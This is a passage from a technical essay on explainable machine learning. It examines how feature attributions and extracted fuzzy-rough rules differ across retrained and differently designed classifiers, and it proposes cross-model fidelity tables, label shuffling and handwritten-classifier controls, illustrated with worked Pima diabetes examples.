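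The freight study also tested whether the highest-ranked features affected the models' predictions. Replacing a model's top five features with their average values changed its predicted probabilities by 18.3 percentage points on average, compared with 4.7 for five random features. This supports the researchers' view that the disagreement reflects real differences between the models. But the random forest was significantly more accurate than every linear and neural model, at 86.8% compared with 83.3% to 85.0%. The tree models and the largest neural network relied mostly on a shipment's quantity, price, weight and value, while the others relied more on its destination and type of product. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from weaker models missing patterns that stronger ones found.

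The choice of measure also matters, because a correlation over all features can overstate or understate agreement. The freight models' rankings of all 47 features had correlations of 0.83 to 0.98 because every model gave most features very little importance, and this hid the disagreement about the top five. In the tree models, the many features with almost no importance changed places from run to run, which lowered the correlation between runs even though the top features stayed much the same. This effect could have contributed to the low agreement in the March study on a text dataset with 856 features, where 61.4% of pairs fell below 0.5.

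Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, compared rankings of features over whole datasets, using 100 random splits of each dataset. In classification, most pairs of methods had an overlap of only 0.2 to 0.3 in their ten most important features, but many of those pairs differed in both the model and the way of measuring importance. The comparison between a linear support vector machine and logistic regression is clearer, because both are linear models and the researchers read importance from the weights of each. Their predictions agreed at 0.917 but their rankings overlapped by only 0.34, so models from the same broad family do not necessarily share an explanation. More accurate models did not generally have more stable rankings.

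These overlaps are hard to interpret because they are averages over very different datasets. The measure averages the share of features that two rankings have in common in their top one, top two and so on up to their top ten. Two random rankings of p features would score 5.5/p on average, which is 0.34 for a dataset on dry beans with 16 features and almost 0 for a tumour dataset with 13,244. The same overlap could therefore be no better than chance on one dataset and show strong agreement on another.

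### Two groups of explanations

Bensmail (2026), in *EvoXplain*, looked for patterns in how explanations change with retraining. Bensmail trained 1,000 logistic regression models for each of ten splits of a breast cancer dataset and calculated a SHAP ranking for each model. The explanations fell into two clear groups in every split, although average accuracy stayed between 0.956 and 0.976. Two groups also appeared in the COMPAS data.

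However, the study varied the models' regularisation, a penalty on large weights, through a setting called C that ranged from 0.01 to 100. With C fixed at 1, all 1,000 explanations in each split formed a single group. For logistic regression, the disagreement therefore came from the choice of C, not from chance.

Bensmail argues that the two groups do not simply separate strong from weak regularisation, because both cover the full range of C and have similar averages. This is hard to reconcile with the method. For given data and C, the program always finds the same model, so when the data are fixed, the explanation depends only on C. Models with nearly equal values of C should therefore have nearly equal explanations and should not repeatedly fall into different groups.

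Judging by the printed figures, the recorded values of C may have been matched to the wrong runs. Values spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 100 have a mean of 10.9 and a standard deviation of 20.6. In one split, the two groups have means of 10.8 and 12.2 and standard deviations of 20.6 and 21.3, which is about what random shuffling would give. If the values were mismatched, the groups may simply be the more and less strongly regularised models.

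The groups still matter in practice, because two analysts could choose different values of C and give patients different reasons and different predictions. In one split, a model from one group gave a malignant tumour a 72% probability of being malignant, and a model from the other gave it 4%. Averaging the attributions would not help, since the average lay between the two groups and resembled few if any of the actual models.

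The study also found two groups among random forests, using 1,000 forests for each of five splits. According to the paper, the forests differed in settings such as tree depth as well as in their random seeds, so the result does not show how much retraining with the same settings would change the explanations.

### Noise from the explainer

Explanations can differ even when the model stays the same. Rawal and colleagues applied four attribution methods to one neural network's prediction that a woman in the Pima data had diabetes. Simple gradients ranked her family-history score as the most important feature. SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients all ranked glucose highly, but SHAP counted her BMI as evidence against diabetes, while LIME and integrated gradients counted it as evidence for diabetes. Comparing explanations across classifiers therefore requires using the same explainer for all of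 them.

Even that is not enough, because SHAP's explanations can change from one run to the next. Filling in absent features from every row of a large dataset takes too long, so analysts usually draw a small background sample, and a different sample can give a different explanation. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured this by changing one seed at a time. They either retrained the model and kept the explainer's settings, or kept the model and drew a new background of 100 rows. They ran each test five times on four datasets: 392 cases of diabetes data, 988 German loan applicants, and two sets of about 45,000 people, one on income and one on credit.

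Retraining usually caused more disagreement than the explainer on the two small datasets, but less on the two large ones. This makes sense because more data tends to make retrained models more alike, while the explainer's background sample stays at 100 rows. The researchers could not completely separate the two effects, because KernelSHAP also samples combinations of features and they could not fully control that step.

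Even the most important feature sometimes changed. With a transformer, a type of neural network, two explanations of the same prediction on the large credit dataset had different top features 42.9% of the time. On the two small datasets, the usual top feature stayed first in 96% to 97% of runs. High confidence in a prediction did not guarantee a stable explanation. The distance between the two sets of attributions could also be small even when the ranking changed, because tiny changes can reorder features with similar values.

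Replacing the random background with a few typical cases found by k-means clustering made repeated explanations much more alike, but often moved them further from those based on the full training data. For a decision tree on the large credit dataset, the top three features differed substantially from the full-data result in 89% of comparisons with k-means and in 6% with random rows. Hwang and colleagues point out that a different background defines a different quantity, so the k-means result is not necessarily an error. Still, stability alone is a poor reason to prefer an explanation. The freight study used 25 cases from k-means as its background, which may have made its rankings look more stable.

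The fuzzy-rough module draws no background sample, so if its clustering always starts from the same guess, any difference between two classifiers' rule bases comes from the classifiers, not the module.

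## How to compare rules across classifiers

Comparing rules across classifiers tests an explainer only if some possible result would count against it. Average rule confidence fails this requirement because, with hard labels, an explainer that reversed the class in every rule would keep the same average. A better comparison checks whether the rules extracted from a model describe that model more closely than the others. In the procedure below, the use of separate cases for rule extraction, the cross-model fidelity table and the share calculated from it are new proposals. The other steps adapt published work.

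### Training the classifiers and extracting the rules

The first step is to divide the cases into three parts, one to train the classifiers, one to extract the rules and one to test them. The rules need separate cases because rules extracted from a forest's training cases would mostly repeat the recorded diagnoses. The Pima data could be divided into fifths, with three for training, one for the rules and one for testing. Rotating these roles five times would make every woman a test case once. The drawback is that each classifier would learn from only about 461 women, and each rule base would have about 154 rules instead of 768.

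Each classifier family is trained several times on different random samples of the same part of the data, since a new seed alone may not change the model. The difference between the rules from two forests is then the baseline for judging the difference between the rules from a forest and those from a logistic regression. *Agree to Disagree* (2021) uses a similar baseline for neural networks of one design. It measures the distance between the explanations for each pair of retrained networks, averages these distances, and subtracts the average from 1.

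The extraction settings must stay the same for every model. These include the symbols, the starting guess for the clustering, λ, the distance, and the order of the features if the method shortens its rules. Five symbols may suit the forest's boundary better than the regression's, in which case fixed settings will put the regression's rules at a disadvantage. Tuning the settings for each model would avoid that, but differences between rule bases could then come from the tuning.

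### Cases on which the models disagree

If two models give a patient the same class, a rule that predicts this class matches both. Only patients the models classify differently can show which model the rules match better, so the comparison has to report results for these patients separately.

Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) divided cases in a related way in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*. They trained logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost on the same split of each dataset, then compared explanations for cases that all three models classified correctly with those for cases that all three got wrong. This suits their question of whether explanations get worse when the models are wrong, but it leaves out every case that some models got right and others got wrong.

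Classifiers may disagree on only a few cases. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond single-model XAI*, trained a nearest-neighbour classifier, a random forest and a neural network on five datasets. The three disagreed on 198 of 1,000 people in an income dataset, but on only four of 50 cases in a cancer dataset, which is too few to support any conclusion.

If two models disagree about 10% of the Pima women, one test part of 154 women contains about 15 disputed cases. If the rules match their own model on 70% of those cases, the standard error is about 0.12, so the result could easily be chance. Testing on each of the five parts in turn gives about 77 disputed cases and a standard error of about 0.05, which is small enough to distinguish 70% from 50%.

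### Comparing the rules directly

The simplest measure is how often rules with the same antecedents have the same consequent. The fuzzy-rough module produces the same antecedents for every classifier, so for its rules this measure is just the share of stored cases on which the classifiers agree, and it does not evaluate the explainer.

*How Good is your Explanation?* (2020) proposes ReCo, a more elaborate measure with the same problem, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) restates it. ReCo assumes that models with contradictory predictions should have different explanations. It takes the distances between different models' explanations of the same case, groups them by whether the models agree, and finds the cut-off that best separates the two groups. The score is the share of agreeing pairs below the cut-off, plus the share of disagreeing pairs above it, minus 1. A score of 1 means perfect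 separation and 0 means none.

ReCo for the same rules depends on whether we count the consequent as part of the explanation. If we compare only the module's antecedents, every distance is 0 and ReCo is 0, the worst possible score. If we include the consequent, the distance is 0 whenever the models agree and above 0 whenever they don't, so ReCo is 1, the best possible score.

Shortened rules, such as those from FRRI, can differ in their antecedents, and for these it helps to compare the cases they cover. If A and B are the sets of cases that two rules cover, their overlap is the Jaccard index

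J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Case d in the six-patient table gave two short rules. "If glucose is medium, then positive" covers c and d, and "if BMI is high, then positive" covers d and e. Together the rules cover three women, but both cover only d, so their Jaccard index J is 1/3, or about 0.33.

Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Learning Auditable Classifier Models*, used this index on a classifier made of readable rules, each with a coefficient that raises or lowers the predicted risk. He called two rules equivalent if J was at least 0.75 and their coefficients had the same sign. He found 733 such pairs between models trained on different parts of a breast cancer dataset. He also removed one feature at a time and retrained the model on the same cases. In one resulting pair, the rules covered exactly the same patients and used the same limits on a tumour's perimeter and concave points, although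 one added a condition on radius error and the other on area error.

Coverage overlap can't show whether two rules use the same features, so a comparison should also report the features they share. It should report the rules' consequents too, because these can differ even when the rules cover nearly the same cases. In another rule-based model, trained on measurements of crabs, Krishnamoorthy found two rules that each covered 38 animals and had 36 in common (Jaccard index J = 0.90), but their coefficients had opposite signs.

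Broad rules also overlap by chance. If two unrelated rules cover fractions a and b of the cases, J is about ab / (a + b − ab). J is then 0.33 when each rule covers half the cases and 0.82, which is above Krishnamoorthy's cut-off, when each covers 90%. A fair comparison would subtract this chance level or leave out very broad rules.

### Testing each model's rules on every model

The main test measures fidelity for every combination of rule set and model. Let F(i, j) be the share of test cases on which the rules from model i predict the same class as model j. For the module, the prediction can come from the nearest rule, with ties broken the same way throughout.

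Suppose we have 100 test women, two forests trained on different samples, and a logistic regression. These invented counts show how the rules from forest 1 perform:

| Group | Women | Rules match forest 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All three models agree | 80 | 74 |
| Only the regression differs | 14 | 11 |
| Only forest 2 differs | 4 | 3 |
| Only forest 1 differs | 2 | 1 |

The rules match forest 1 on 89 women. They match the regression on the same 74 women in the first group, on the other 3 of the 14, on the same 3 in the third group, and on the other woman in the last group, which makes 81. Similar counts for the other two rule bases might complete the table like this:

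| Rules from | Fidelity to forest 1 | Fidelity to forest 2 | Fidelity to regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest 1 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Forest 2 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Regression | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

Each set of rules predicts its own model best, with an average fidelity of 0.887, compared with 0.860 for the other forest and 0.815 for a model from the other family. But the rules from forest 1 predict forest 2 as well as forest 2's own rules do, so they seem to capture what the forests share rather than how they differ. This need not be a fault, since even Rawal and colleagues want explanations to stay the same when two models work in the same way.

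The explainer should also show a larger margin where the models disagree more. With two classes, this follows largely from arithmetic. Let D be the share of cases on which models i and j disagree, and let s be the share of those on which the rules from i match i. The cases on which the models agree cancel out, so

F(i, i) − F(i, j) = D(2s − 1).

For forest 1 and the regression, D is 0.16 and s, the own-model share, is 12/16, which gives the margin of 0.08. For any fixed s above one half, the margin grows with D, so s is the informative number. The explainer fails if s is one half or less.

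A single own-model share can still be misleading, because simple rules may resemble the regression whichever model they come from. The regression's rules would then pass the check even if they described nothing specific to it. Averaging the two models' shares corrects for this. If the two rule bases are identical, every disputed case counts for one model and against the other, so the average is exactly 0.5. In the example, the average is 0.72 for forest 1 and the regression (12/16 and 11/16) and 0.67 for the two forests (4/6 each), though six disputed cases would be far too few in practice.

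A small decision tree trained on the same outputs should go through the same test. If the tree's average share were 0.85, then 0.72 would be a poor result for the fuzzy-rough rules.

Studies that test explanations on a second model usually reward those that also hold for that model. The cross-model table does the opposite, because rules that fit another model just as well aren't specific to their own. The closest published design is *Predictive Credit* (2026), which tests explanations of machine-learning experiments. A forecaster predicts an experiment's result with no explanation, with the matching explanation, or with one taken from another experiment. In two of its datasets, the swapped explanation came from a run that differed only in its random seed. The effect went in the same direction in three quarters of these pairs, so a swapped explanation can easily be right. The cross-model table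 has the same weakness when the models rarely disagree.

The calculation takes little computing time. Six families, ten retrainings and five rotations require 300 models, but these are small, and each rule base needs only about 12,000 comparisons between rules. By contrast, one run of KernelSHAP on 9,000 test cases took Hwang and colleagues about 24 hours on a data-centre graphics processor.

The table doesn't show whether a model gives the right outputs for different reasons than the classifier. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of language models, distinguishes agreement on outputs from agreement on which inputs matter, tested by removing inputs one at a time. It warns that agreement on outputs can be high while agreement on inputs is low. High fidelity also doesn't mean that the rules predict diabetes well. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), linear approximations closely followed a neural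 network's outputs but predicted the data less well than the network, and sometimes less well than a linear model trained directly on the data.

### Shuffled labels

Some results, such as the effect of λ on confidence, appear whatever the labels are. Shuffling the labels shows how large these results are. Pereira and colleagues describe randomising labels or model parameters as a common sanity check, but they left it out because they consider it more useful for deep learning.

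One test shuffles the diagnoses before training, so the classifiers learn noise. A faithful explainer should still describe these classifiers, so high fidelity is not a failure here. A second test shuffles a classifier's outputs among the stored cases before the rules are extracted, which breaks the link between the rules and the classifier. Any result that remains after this second shuffle does not depend on how the classifier assigns classes to particular patients.

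The six-patient table is small enough to try every shuffle. The forest classified two women as negative, and there are 15 ways to choose two women out of six. With hard labels, the simple distance and λ = 1, the mean rule confidence is:

| Arrangements | Mean confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 (the forest's own) | 0.748 |
| 1 | 0.710 |
| 11 | 0.671 |
| 2 | 0.632 |

The average over all 15 arrangements is 0.673, so random labels score 90% as high as the forest's on average. The forest's own arrangement still ranks first, because its two negative women are close together and far from most of the others. Average confidence therefore contains some information about the classifier, but a reader who sees only 0.748 can't tell how much. With hundreds of cases, a thousand random shuffles of the labels would give a good estimate of the chance level.

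In the cross-model table, shuffling should bring the average own-model share down to about 0.5. The share can stay slightly higher if one model predicts "positive" more often than the other, because shuffled rules preserve that difference. The shuffled result is therefore a safer baseline for the real result than 0.5.

Hwang and colleagues used a different random baseline for SHAP, generating rankings by randomly disturbing a common order of features. They then counted how often real explanations disagreed more than these rankings did. On the large credit dataset, disagreement over the top three features exceeded the baseline in 10% to 65% of comparisons, depending on the model and sampling method. This method requires choosing how strongly to disturb the order. Shuffling avoids that choice, but it tests only the case where the link to the classifier is completely broken.

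### Classifiers built to use known features

The last control is to check whether the rules include the features the classifier uses, when we know what those are. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the features that determine the true outcome from those that influence the model's prediction. An explanation of the model should match the second set.

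When we train a classifier on artificial data, we may know which features determine the labels without knowing which ones the classifier uses. *OpenXAI* (2022) gives an example in which the true labels depend on features A and B but the trained model uses C and D. An explanation that names C and D is right about the model, but we would mark it wrong if we compared it with the data. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) shows a neural network whose decision boundary does not match the importance scores built into its training data.

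It is safer to write the classifier by hand, for instance "positive if glucose is above 0.6", and apply it to the real women. This keeps the real correlations between features and leaves no doubt about what the classifier uses. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues note that earlier work built classifiers from rules, but object that such classifiers suit only explainers that work from inputs and outputs. The fuzzy-rough module is such an explainer, so the objection doesn't apply here.

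Two numbers summarise the result. The first is the share of the features used by the classifier that appear in the rules, and the second is the share of the features in the rules that the classifier uses. For the glucose classifier, the module's full-length rules score 1 on the first and 1/8 on the second. They would score the same if the classifier used only age, so the module is certain to fail this control. Shortened rules could pass or fail depending on the order of the features, so the test should include several orders.

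Miró-Nicolau and colleagues measure the importance of each part of an input by removing it and recording how much the model's output changes. This can miss features when any one of them is enough to produce the output. If a classifier returns "positive" when either glucose or BMI is high, and a patient has both, removing either one changes nothing, so both get an importance of 0. With a handwritten classifier, testers can see the "or" and should check explanations against the written condition instead. Measuring importance by removal also favours explainers that use the same method. Pereira and colleagues found that feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its average, often scored above 0.98 on a faithfulness measure that also alters features, and they suggest that this similarity inflated the score.

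This control takes almost no work, but it uses handwritten classifiers, which are simpler than trained ones. An explainer that fails to identify the single feature in a one-line classifier is unlikely to do better on a forest, while one that passes may still fail on a forest.

### Averaging explanations over models

Vascotto and colleagues propose combining the explanations instead of comparing them. For each case, they calculate feature attributions for the nearest-neighbour classifier, the forest and the neural network, scale each set to the same length and average the results. If one model predicts the opposite class, they first reverse the signs of its attributions so that all three refer to the same class.

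Vascotto and colleagues expected the combined explanation to be more stable where the three models agree. They tested this by using its stability under small changes to the input to separate agreed from disputed cases. The score for this separation was about 0.6 on three datasets, 0.50 (chance level) on white wine, and 0.92 on the cancer data, which had only four disputed cases. They acknowledge that averaging can also hide strong effects. If two models give a feature an attribution of v and the third gives it −2v, the average is 0.

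A more basic objection to averaging is that the average may not describe any model in use, so a loan applicant can't learn from it how the bank's model reached its decision. Averaging makes more sense when the bank combines all three models' votes, or when a researcher wants to know which features good models share. Rules are also harder to average than numbers. One could keep only the short rules that every model supports, but these would be least informative about the cases where the models disagree.

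Thackshanaramana suggests keeping the separate explanations and reporting how well they agree. The proposed reliability score is the average rank correlation between the models' attributions for one case. When the score for four models was above 0.7, a fifth model's explanation agreed with theirs 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when it was below 0.5. When the score is low, Thackshanaramana recommends sending the case to a person instead of giving any model's explanation as the official reason. But a low score doesn't make the deployed model's explanation wrong, and withholding it would leave the applicant without the reasons for the model's decision. It would be better to give that explanation and add that the explanations for other, equally accurate models would have been different.
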